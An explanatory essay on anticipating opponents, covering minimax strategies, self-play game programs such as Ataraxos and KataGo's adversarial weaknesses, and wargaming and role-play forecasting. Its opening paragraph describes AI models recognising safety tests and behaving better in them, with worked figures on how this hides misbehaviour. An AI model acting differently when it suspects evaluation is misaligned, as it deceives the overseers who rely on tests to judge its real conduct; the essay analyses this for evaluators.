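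In 2026, people who test AI models for safety face a form of this problem, because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. If a model then behaves differently from how it would in real use, the test doesn't measure its real behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of their runs. If the model writes that it suspects a test in half of the tests it recognises, discarding those runs raises the rate to only 3.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. To correct it, testers need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

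## Equilibrium strategies as a substitute for prediction

Holmes can avoid the regress by tossing a coin. If he gets out at Dover on heads and at Canterbury on tails, he has an even chance of escaping wherever Moriarty goes. Moriarty can't predict the station even if he reproduces Holmes's reasoning in full, because the choice depends on the coin toss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that each side has a strategy of this kind in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Such a strategy guarantees a minimum average result even against an opponent who knows it, so a player who uses one doesn't have to predict the other side.

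### Solving the guard's problem

When the thief could see where the guard was standing, the guard's best option was to stand at A and lose 60. Suppose instead that the thief has to choose a site without seeing him, and the guard stands at A with probability *p*. A raid on A succeeds only if the guard is at B, so the expected loss is 100 × (1 − *p*). The expected loss from a raid on B is 60 × *p*. Raising *p* makes A safer and B more exposed, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal. At that point *p* is 0.625 and the expected loss from either raid is 37.5.

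The guard can do this by drawing a card each night from a set of eight, five marked A and three marked B. He can even tell the thief how many cards of each kind there are, because at those odds both raids are worth the same. But he has to hide the card he draws. A thief who saw it would always raid the other site, and the average loss would be 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 100 = 75, which is worse than standing at A every night.

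The thief can do a similar calculation. If he raids A with probability *q*, he gains 60 × (1 − *q*) on average when the guard is at A and 100 × *q* when the guard is at B. These are equal when *q* is 0.375, and he then gains 37.5 on average wherever the guard stands. He raids the more valuable site less often because the guard is usually there. So the guard can keep the average loss to at most 37.5, and the thief can keep it to at least 37.5. Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that these two figures always match in a two-player zero-sum game. Neither man can gain by changing only his own odds, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

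The guard's guarantee depends only on his own losses. Adversarial risk analysis needed a guess at what the goods were worth to the thief, and Foster and Young showed that small hidden differences in such values can make an opponent impossible to predict. The eight cards avoid both problems. Even if the thief has a grudge against the owner of B or picks his targets by superstition, the guard still loses 37.5 per raid. Los Angeles International Airport began to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols on similar principles in 2007, using a program from Milind Tambe's group.

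### Exploiting an opponent and being exploited

A guard who keeps this guarantee gives up the chance to exploit a predictable thief. Against a thief who raids A 80% of the time out of habit, a guard who always stands at A loses 12 per raid on average, while a guard who draws cards still loses 37.5. But if the thief drops the habit and goes to B, the guard at A loses 60. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses than equilibrium play against the opponent best suited to beat it. For always standing at A, it is 60 − 37.5 = 22.5.

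The guard can also choose a strategy in between. The table shows his expected loss per raid when the thief keeps to his habit, and when the thief knows the guard's odds and makes the best reply.

| Guard's chance of standing at A | Loss if the habit continues | Loss against the best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 25.6 | 48 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 18.8 | 54 | 16.5 |
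| 100% | 12 | 60 | 22.5 |

The more the guard exploits the habit, the more exploitable he becomes. If the thief will either keep to the habit or go to B, standing at A is the better bet when the guard is more than 47% sure the habit will continue. He would need good reasons for that confidence, since the thief may have formed the habit in order to break it on the night of a large raid.

In the two-site game, a guard who plays the equilibrium strategy gains nothing from facing a weak thief, because both sites give the thief the same expected haul of 37.5. Most games, however, have plenty of bad moves. If a third site held goods worth only 10, the guard would never stand there, because the thief can expect more elsewhere, and a thief who raided it would take only 10. An equilibrium player can therefore beat weaker opponents by a wide margin without knowing anything about them, as long as they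 make mistakes of this sort.

### How programs find such strategies

Few games are small enough to solve by hand. In self-play, a program looks for a good strategy by playing against copies of itself and adjusting its play based on the results. An early version from 1951, called fictitious play, can be illustrated with the guard's game. Each night, each man makes the best reply to the other's record so far. The guard goes to A if the thief has raided A on more than 37.5% of nights, and otherwise to B. The thief goes to B if the guard has been at A on more than 62.5% of nights, and otherwise to A.

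If both start at A, the thief switches to B on the second night, the guard follows him there on the fourth, and the thief goes back to A on the sixth. Their choices never settle, but in the long run the guard spends 62.5% of his nights at A and the thief 37.5%. Mathematicians have proved that these long-run shares approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. To get the guarantee, the guard has to choose at random in those proportions instead of following the nightly rule, which a thief could easily learn to predict.

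Self-play can produce bluffing in the same way. In the poker example, copies that never bluff will meet copies that fold to every bet, so betting with a worthless hand wins the pot. Bluffing becomes more common until calling wins more than folding. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017 using a related method, counterfactual regret minimisation. This method tracks each move's regret, which is how much better the move would have done than the program's actual play. It favours the moves with the most regret and uses the average of all the strategies it has tried.

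Larger games have too many situations for a program to keep a record of each, so developers use a neural network instead. Averaging every past version of a network is awkward, but if developers use only the latest version, it may keep cycling through strategies, like the two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash, a 2022 program from Google DeepMind, deals with this by changing the game slightly. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, the developers first add a pull towards a reference strategy, which makes the learning settle. They then make the resulting strategy the new reference and repeat.

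### Ataraxos and Stratego

DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces, including bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are, but not what each piece is until it fights. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10<sup>535</sup> possible game states. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, but DeepNash did not clearly surpass the best human players.

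*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced the program Ataraxos in a November 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. If the two had been equally good, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games.

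The program used the same strategy throughout the match. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next, which Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered a large handicap for the program. Keeping the strategy fixed would be no handicap if it were an equilibrium strategy. A fixed strategy can include random choices, like the guard's cards, so an opponent who has studied it for weeks still doesn't know which card will come up.

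According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, the program learned by playing 163 million games against itself. Its developers dealt with the circling problem by letting it make large changes of strategy early in training and small ones later. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days. DeepNash had used 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for two to three months and played about 34 times as many games.

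Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, which DeepNash doesn't do. Go programs have long done this by examining the positions that a move could lead to. Hidden information makes it harder, because the value of a move depends on what the opponent will conclude from it. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of bluffing, which is worth less the more the opponent expects it. The opponent's pieces could also be arranged in far too many ways to check them all.

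Ataraxos handles the number of arrangements with a belief model, a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Suppose an enemy piece is equally likely to be a bomb, which can't move, or the marshal, the strongest piece. If a marshal would have moved by now in 80% of games and this piece hasn't, the chance it is a bomb rises to 83%. The program samples complete arrangements that fit such estimates, so the piece is a bomb in about five out of six of them. It then plays out each candidate move in every sampled arrangement and uses the results to choose a move.

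So the program still makes predictions, but about hidden pieces rather than the opponent's character. An opponent can try to mislead it, for example by leaving the marshal unmoved for longer than usual. The program's training partners also stood to gain from such tricks, so it should have learned roughly how much to infer from a piece staying still. Niemeijer's results suggest that it is hard to fool, at least for a person with only 20 games to try.

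The Ukrainian news report *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (InternetUA, 2026) says that Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people who challenged it at the 2025 world championship, and that the same design beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a variant of the game.

### Fog-of-war chess and Generals.io

Two other programs reached a superhuman level in games with hidden information at about the same time. In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which was significantly stronger at this game than the previous best program and human players, including the world's best.

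Obscuro's main advance is searching without first listing every situation that fits what both players know in common. Earlier poker programs started from such a list. In two-player Texas hold'em, the list is manageable because a player's two private cards make only 1,326 possible hands. In fog-of-war chess, it can be far too long to write out because the players have seen different squares and neither knows what the other has seen.

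Generals.io is an online war game in which two players simultaneously move armies around a grid, one move every half second, and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area next to their own territory and a scoreboard of both sides' total land and troops. Feints and attacks from behind are common. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. The program played only against the current version of itself and was rewarded only for winning.

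They then put one fixed version on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, counting a few games played after the two months. The margin is much narrower than Ataraxos's. The 32–18 result alone would be weak evidence, but the program faced hundreds of opponents who could study its play.

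The Generals.io results also support the idea that an average strategy is safer than the latest one. Straka and colleagues released a running average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was well under way, the average beat the latest version in every comparison. They suggest that it retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets. The network also seems to have learned to infer hidden information without a separate belief model. After the two sides had met but before the enemy base was visible, one component of the network focused most on a part of the map at or next to the base 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess.

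### The holes in KataGo

Self-play doesn't always produce a strategy that is safe against every opponent. The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Their best adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans, but the adversary loses to human amateurs.

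The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than copies of itself, and it could query KataGo's network for its likely move in any position. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Searching more positions per move helped KataGo only partly. At ten million positions per move, far more than in normal use, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

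People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, which is normally enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Exploiting the flaw is much more effective than playing well. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He had a head start of two stones in each game and avoided fights to protect his lead. The versions of KataGo were different, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the handicaps differ by eleven stones.

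These results give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. If two players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play wins at least half the games on average, counting a draw as half a win. KataGo's opponent wins 97% of games, so KataGo falls short of equilibrium by at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because that would require finding the best possible reply to KataGo in a game with about 10<sup>172</sup> positions.

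*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against the attack, and new adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, which cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but training the adversary further raised it to 92%. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture.

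Tseng and colleagues next ran a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it. The new attacker mostly failed when the defender searched more positions, but the final attacker from the arms race won 42% of games even against a defender that examined 65,536 positions per move. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer trained from scratch, which lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

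Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human beginner who has seen one such ring can easily deal with the others, but the programs had to learn each variation separately. Defending against a known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much. The security firm had the same problem when it retrained on last month's burglaries, because attackers look for methods the defender hasn't seen.

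### Why the results differ

The evidence doesn't show that Ataraxos has reached equilibrium and KataGo hasn't, mainly because the two programs faced very different tests. Niemeijer had 20 games and his own judgement to find a weakness in Ataraxos. The attackers of KataGo had direct access to its network's outputs and more than 2,000 processor-days of training. People had played against KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program found it. A similar weakness in Ataraxos could easily have gone undetected in a three-week match.

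Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes KataGo's weakness, because a program gains little from exploring against an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning. Suppose a program trains by playing both guard and thief, and both sides overlook a skylight at site A. Thousands of games will pass without a loss through the skylight, and both sides will rate A as secure. The proofs that self-play reaches equilibrium assume that each side finds the best reply to the other, even if that reply is to use the skylight, but a neural network may fail to find it.

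Methods designed to approach equilibrium, such as DeepNash's, or those that train against a varied population of opponents might explore more. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying them, but neither group tested whether they fix the weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that special methods are unnecessary. Straka and colleagues cite a study by Rudolph and others that compared methods on standard benchmark games by measuring exploitability. Simple self-play with careful tuning did as well as the specialised methods or better. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, this result went against a long-held assumption in the field. But a method that explores a small game thoroughly could still miss much of Stratego.

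Hidden information seems less likely to be the explanation. It forces a program to randomise so that it is harder to predict, but a Go program with unlimited computing could play perfectly without randomising. KataGo loses because it evaluates certain positions incorrectly, not because it fails to randomise, and a Stratego program could make the same kind of error. A direct test would be to train an adversary against Ataraxos with the same access and effort that Wang and colleagues used on KataGo. Ataraxos's developers have published code, so others could try. Until someone does, we can conclude only that self-play can produce strategies that the best people can't beat in a reasonable number of games, which is weaker than the guarantee von Neumann proved.

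### Where the guarantee runs out

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy carries its guarantee only in a two-player zero-sum game with known rules. The guarantee can fail once there is a third player. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and any odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, each breaks even on average, and none can gain by changing alone. But if two of them secretly agree to always match each other, the third will be the odd one out in half the rounds and lose $1 per round on average. The third player is still following an equilibrium strategy, but it protects only against one other player changing at a time.

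When players share some interests, a guaranteed payoff may be a poor goal. In Gartzke's example, either state could guarantee itself an average of $30 by fighting over the $100, but both could get more by agreeing on a split. To find such a split, each state needs some idea of what the other will accept.

Shared interests also tend to produce many equilibria. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who follows one while everyone else follows the other will crash. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy gives the same guarantee whichever equilibrium the opponent is following. According to InternetUA, a program with the same design as Ataraxos learned Hanabi, a card game in which the players cooperate by giving each other hints. But copies of a program can develop a private code that a human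 partner wouldn't understand.

The guard also has to know how much he would lose at each site. If the goods at B are worth 100, like those at A, he should stand at each site half the time and lose an average of 50 per raid. If he kept using his eight cards, he would lose an average of 62.5 to a thief who knew what the goods at B were worth. Knowing what the thief wants would let the guard do better than the guarantee. For example, if the thief has no buyer for the goods at A, the guard can stand at B every night and lose nothing.

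Moves that the guard doesn't know about are worse. Suppose there is a forgotten loading bay with goods worth 80. A guard who knew about it could divide his time among three places and hold the average loss to about 51. A guard who doesn't know about it will never stand there, so a thief who finds it will take 80 every time. Games have published rules that list every legal move, but armies, terrorists and burglars sometimes win by doing something nobody had listed.

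The board game Diplomacy shows what can happen when several of these conditions fail. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at once. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained a program from scratch by self-play on a version of Diplomacy without messages. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. It had apparently found a different equilibrium, like a driver who has learned to drive on the other side of the road.

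Cicero, which the company (by then renamed Meta) announced in November 2022, therefore relied on a model of how people play. Its developers trained it on records of human games, including the players' messages. Before each turn, it predicted what every player would do given the conversation so far, and looked for moves that would do well without differing too much from what a person might choose. It then wrote messages to suit its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. Cicero had to predict what people would do because an alliance is only worth making with someone who will understand it and probably keep to it. Its model of people was useful partly because most players didn't know they were playing against a program and had no chance to adapt to it.

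### An adaptive opponent in a combat simulator

The US Marine Corps is trying out an AI opponent in a simulator that is closer to war than a board game is. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Corps's university scheduled an online tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Members of the armed forces, civilian officials and defence contractors could apply to play against a program in Command Professional Edition, a detailed simulator of modern combat. The games involve drone swarms and groups of warships built around aircraft carriers.

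The program comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who also worked on Libratus and Obscuro. The Marine Corps' announcement calls it "not a scripted computer opponent" and says it uses game theory to anticipate its opponents and adjust during each game. It may not learn from one game to the next, since a program can respond to everything its opponent does while following a fixed strategy, as Ataraxos did. The players, however, will be able to learn from their past games by discussing them with a language model that points out weaknesses in their decisions.

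Four months of play by many people would test the program much more thoroughly than Niemeijer's 20 games could test Ataraxos, though less thoroughly than an adversary trained for the purpose would. A win would show that the program plays well in the simulator, with any errors it contains about missiles, sensors and damage. Engineers can check some of these details against real equipment. The simulator's designers also decided which moves are possible, and whoever wrote the scenarios decided what counts as winning. A real enemy would have its own aims and might find moves that the designers left out.

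## Wargames, in which people play the opponent

A combat simulator can calculate how far a missile flies, but not what a human enemy would decide to do with it. Armed forces have long dealt with this by having people play the enemy in wargames. Under the American analyst Peter Perla's definition, a wargame involves no actual forces, and players on opposing sides shape events and respond to them. Rubel, then head of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, adopts this definition in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) and adds that a computer program isn't a wargame by itself, because a wargame needs human players.

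### One turn at a time

Suppose a security company wants to test its plan for the guard. Some of its staff play the guard and others the thieves, in separate rooms, with an umpire between them. Each team starts by reading a written scenario. Both teams learn that the guard begins the night at site A, that site B has an alarm, and that the drive between the sites takes 12 minutes. Only the thieves learn that they need 20 minutes to empty site A.

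Each team discusses its options and hands the umpire a sealed move, so neither can react to the other's choice. The guards decide to stay at A, and the thieves decide to throw a stone through a window at B and hide outside A. The umpire opens both moves and works out the result, a step called adjudication. He then tells each team only what it could have observed. The guards learn that the alarm at B is ringing, and the thieves learn that the guard is still at A.

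The second turn starts from this new situation. The guards send their man to B, and the thieves enter A as soon as he leaves. Even if he turns round the moment he sees the broken window, he will be away for 24 minutes, so the thieves get out with four minutes to spare. In the debrief, the thieves explain that they expected the guard to answer any alarm. The guards admit that their plan didn't cover whether he should.

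A computer could have calculated the driving times, but nobody had modelled the stone through the window. A player thought of it because he was trying to win. Wargamers calculate the parts of a conflict they know how to calculate and let people supply the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that even a careful person cannot list the things that would never occur to him. Another player with a reason to look for them may think of a few.

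### Rules, umpires and discussion

The umpire in this example only had to add up driving times, but battles are harder to adjudicate. In a rule-bound game, written rules and tables determine the outcome of every movement, sighting and fight, often with the help of dice. Prussian officers took up such games in the 1820s, but the rules were slow to apply, and by the 1870s some officers preferred to let an experienced umpire judge the results.

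Rubel gives more weight to the outcome of a rule-bound game than to that of an umpired one, provided that the rules represent reality well, because nobody can steer a rule-bound game. Umpires sometimes have to steer because the organisers need a certain situation to arise by, say, the second afternoon, so they work backwards and decide what must have happened to produce it. In a game about how staffs handle reports, they might sink several ships just to give the staff something to report. An analyst would be wrong to count those sinkings later as evidence that the ships were vulnerable. Rubel thinks umpired games can expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win. Steering was also at issue in the dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise described in the next section.

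In a seminar game, the participants talk through a scenario and say what they would do. If an event produces nothing except what people said, Rubel doesn't count it as a wargame. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". The security company's staff could easily have agreed in a seminar that the guard should answer alarms, without finding out what happens when he does.

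### What one game can show

Rubel argues for wargames using a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley's 1991 dissertation. The scale starts with problems that engineers can solve because they know everything relevant. It moves on to problems that involve chance, such as where a submarine is or whether a missile will hit it, and then to conflicts in which everyone knows the starting position but the outcome depends on what each side chooses, like the one the guard solved with his eight cards. It ends with problems that analysts understand too poorly to state in any of these ways. Rubel places war in this last group and argues that some of its problems can be studied only with games.

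A single play can show that something is possible. If the driving times are right, the stone through the window disproves any claim that the company's plan covers every case. Games can also uncover gaps that people can then confirm outside the game. Rubel describes one that showed that no American armed service had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In another, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than expect it to arrive automatically.

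The players' reasoning may be useful even if the scenario never occurs. Thieves who expect guards to answer every alarm could use the same trick at other sites.

Probabilities are much harder to learn from games. Suppose ten groups play a crisis game and none escalates to war. If the true chance of escalation were 26% per game, ten peaceful games in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence, ten peaceful games therefore rule out only rates above about 26%. One peaceful game rules out only rates above 95%, and lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 peaceful games with no escalation. If five of the ten games had escalated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

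Most wargames are played once, according to Rubel, so their results can also depend heavily on luck. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Analysts would recognise such a result as a freak if the game were played a thousand times, but they usually have only one play to judge from.

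Pooling the results of different games does not reliably solve this problem. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to findings that came up more often. But most of the findings were comments by senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts repeatedly, so one person's opinion could be counted several times.

The way organisers run a game can also determine what they conclude from it. The Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000 put players on the brink of a war in which they had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small group playing the national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions, and the commanders below them struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The official report praised the speed that computer networks had given them. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the national leadership's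 decisions were too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

### Two games about the Pacific war

Between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College played out a war with Japan more than a hundred times. Chester Nimitz, who studied there and later commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said long afterwards that because of the games, nothing in the war had surprised them except the kamikazes, the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots that began in 1944.

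Taken literally, this is false, since both the attack on Pearl Harbor and the range of Japan's torpedoes surprised the navy. Nimitz probably meant that the games had included something like each of the war's main events. Even if that is true, it isn't much evidence that wargames can predict a war. More than a hundred games will include many different wars, and a veteran will tend to remember the ones that resemble what happened. Judging the games as forecasts would also require counting everything in them that never happened. The kamikazes are an example of a move that an enemy may invent under pressure and that, like the guard's forgotten loading bay, is missing from every list.

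There is better evidence that the navy learned something from the games. Rubel reports that they repeatedly showed the need for supply bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands on the way to the Philippines. Many officers wanted to sail directly from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines, and their view prevailed until the mid-1930s, but during the war the fleet advanced through those islands. This lesson depended largely on distance and fuel, which don't change when the enemy learns.

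In the best-known Japanese game, held shortly before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the staff of the Combined Fleet rehearsed its plan to capture the American base there. American aircraft from Midway sank a Japanese carrier in the game, but the umpires put it back into play. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. Historians have often cited the umpires' decision as a sign of "victory disease", the overconfidence that follows easy wins.

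Rubel thinks the umpires were right, because the carrier sank after a very lucky dice roll for bombers in level flight, which had generally failed to hit ships. The real battle supports him, because level bombers from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. He thinks the serious mistake came when someone asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on Midway, which is roughly what happened in the battle. The plan relied on surprise and there was no time to write another, so the staff seem to have ignored the question. They did not even add searches in the direction an ambush would come from.

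Rubel's source for this is a book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval airman. Later historians, notably Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully in *Shattered Sword* (2005), have shown that Fuchida was wrong about important parts of the battle, so his account of the game may be unreliable too. If it is accurate, the staff saw the possibility that mattered most but could not tell from the game how likely it was. Games produce many possibilities, and people remember the ones that came true.

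### Testing role-play on real disputes

Researchers need conflicts whose outcomes they already know to test whether people playing roles can predict what an opponent will do. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one, for a total of eight.

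Everyone worked from the same description of a conflict, usually with the names disguised, and the same list of three to six possible decisions. Some students read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same by email, and in the first study they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Other students acted the conflict out, each taking one role. The group met, argued and bargained until it reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Green counted the group's decision as its forecast.

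The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
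| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If they were no better than the game theorists, they would beat them in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The most common role-play result was right in seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who had done earlier studies of role-play, asked 77 people to guess the results. The median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

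The benefit seems to come from the interaction. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to think through how each party would see the conflict, without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and students 33%, while groups that interacted were right 60% of the time. Imagining the other side's point of view was little better than guessing. Role-playing may work better because the players actually react to each other's offers and refusals, while a person thinking alone has to guess those reactions.

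How often role-players reach each result can also be informative, even when the most common result is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation between a publisher and a forecasting institute over a journal's royalties, which ended with the contract being cancelled. Unaided judges had put the chance of cancellation at 12%, compared with 42% from role-playing.

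### Objections to the role-play studies

The role-plays covered just eight conflicts, most of them about pay or business. Only the dispute over the Euphrates involved two states close to war, and game theorists found that one the easiest. In most of the conflicts, the parties could meet and had something to gain from a settlement. None of the role-plays tested whether students can predict an enemy who is hiding his forces.

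Green also made the forecasters' task easier by giving them a list of possible decisions, and in six of the eight conflicts the list was drawn up after the outcome was known. Real planners would have to write the list themselves and might leave out the opponent's eventual decision. For three of the conflicts, most of the five raters on a panel thought no option fully matched what had happened. But when the panel scored the options from 0 to 10 for how useful they would have been as forecasts, role-players still did best, averaging 6.6 against 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for random choice.

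The comparison tests game theorists rather than game theory itself, since Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models of the conflicts. They were also unpaid, and only 21 of the 558 people he first contacted sent in forecasts.

Leaving out one of the original conflicts lowered the game theorists' average accuracy. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a dangerous drug, and the game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts, compared with 76% for the role-players. Armstrong argued for excluding it because the consumers on the other side took no part in the role-play. With it included, the averages are 63% for role-players, 37% for game theorists and 31% for students judging alone. The exclusion therefore matters to the claim that game theorists do no better than students, but it has little effect on the role-players' lead.

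The forecasts were right 62% of the time even though students played the ministers and managers. Unsuitable players would be expected to make forecasts worse, so using students is a less serious objection than it seems. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green tried a version of this in the steel case by giving leading roles to students who were natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of the eight groups cast this way were right, compared with five of the other nine, so the casting made no clear difference.

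The most serious weakness is the lack of independent replication. Armstrong had collected the role-play results for four of Green's first six conflicts. With the journal editor's permission, he also told Green that the 2002 paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. He then published a favourable assessment of the paper. Armstrong disclosed all this. Both men invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work, Green in his reply to critics, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), but the two men did the later studies themselves. The results are good evidence that acting out a negotiation predicts its outcome better than thinking about it, but another group should repeat the work before anyone relies on the 62% figure.

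Even a good forecast may be ignored. In 1999, managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their rivals in a newly divided market. They disregarded the behaviour they saw because it was so different from what they expected. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

### Games played hundreds of times

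Some researchers now run wargames as experiments, repeating one game many times and changing a single feature. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports on SIGNAL, an online three-player game used to test whether countries would be more likely to use nuclear weapons if their arsenals included "tailored" ones, such as weapons with a small explosive yield. There had been no nuclear war between nuclear powers to provide data.

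Three players each run an imaginary country on a map of hexagons for five rounds and score points by building, gathering resources and keeping territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In each round, the players first place tokens on the map to signal where they may act, and they can bluff by placing tokens where they don't plan to act. They also put cards face down. The back of each card shows whether it is for building, conventional forces or nuclear weapons, but not exactly what it does. The players then take turns in a random order to decide which cards to use. The rules determine every result, so the game needs no umpire.

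The dataset covers 425 games and 1,275 players. In 209 games the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey that put similar scenarios to people who were not playing. In both the survey and the game, people substituted low-yield weapons for high-yield ones. Tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. This difference is a reason for caution about surveys, since respondents never have to deal with an opponent's reply.

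With this many games, sampling error is much less of a problem. The margin of error on the difference between the two sets of games is at most about 9.5 percentage points either way. But however precise the estimate of nuclear use is, it applies only to SIGNAL players, some of whom the researchers recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, who also work on SIGNAL, suggest using data from such games to build and validate models of conflict, because real crises provide so little data. This is reasonable for building models, but it can't validate them as models of real conflict, because even a model that matches SIGNAL perfectly could share all of the game's faults.

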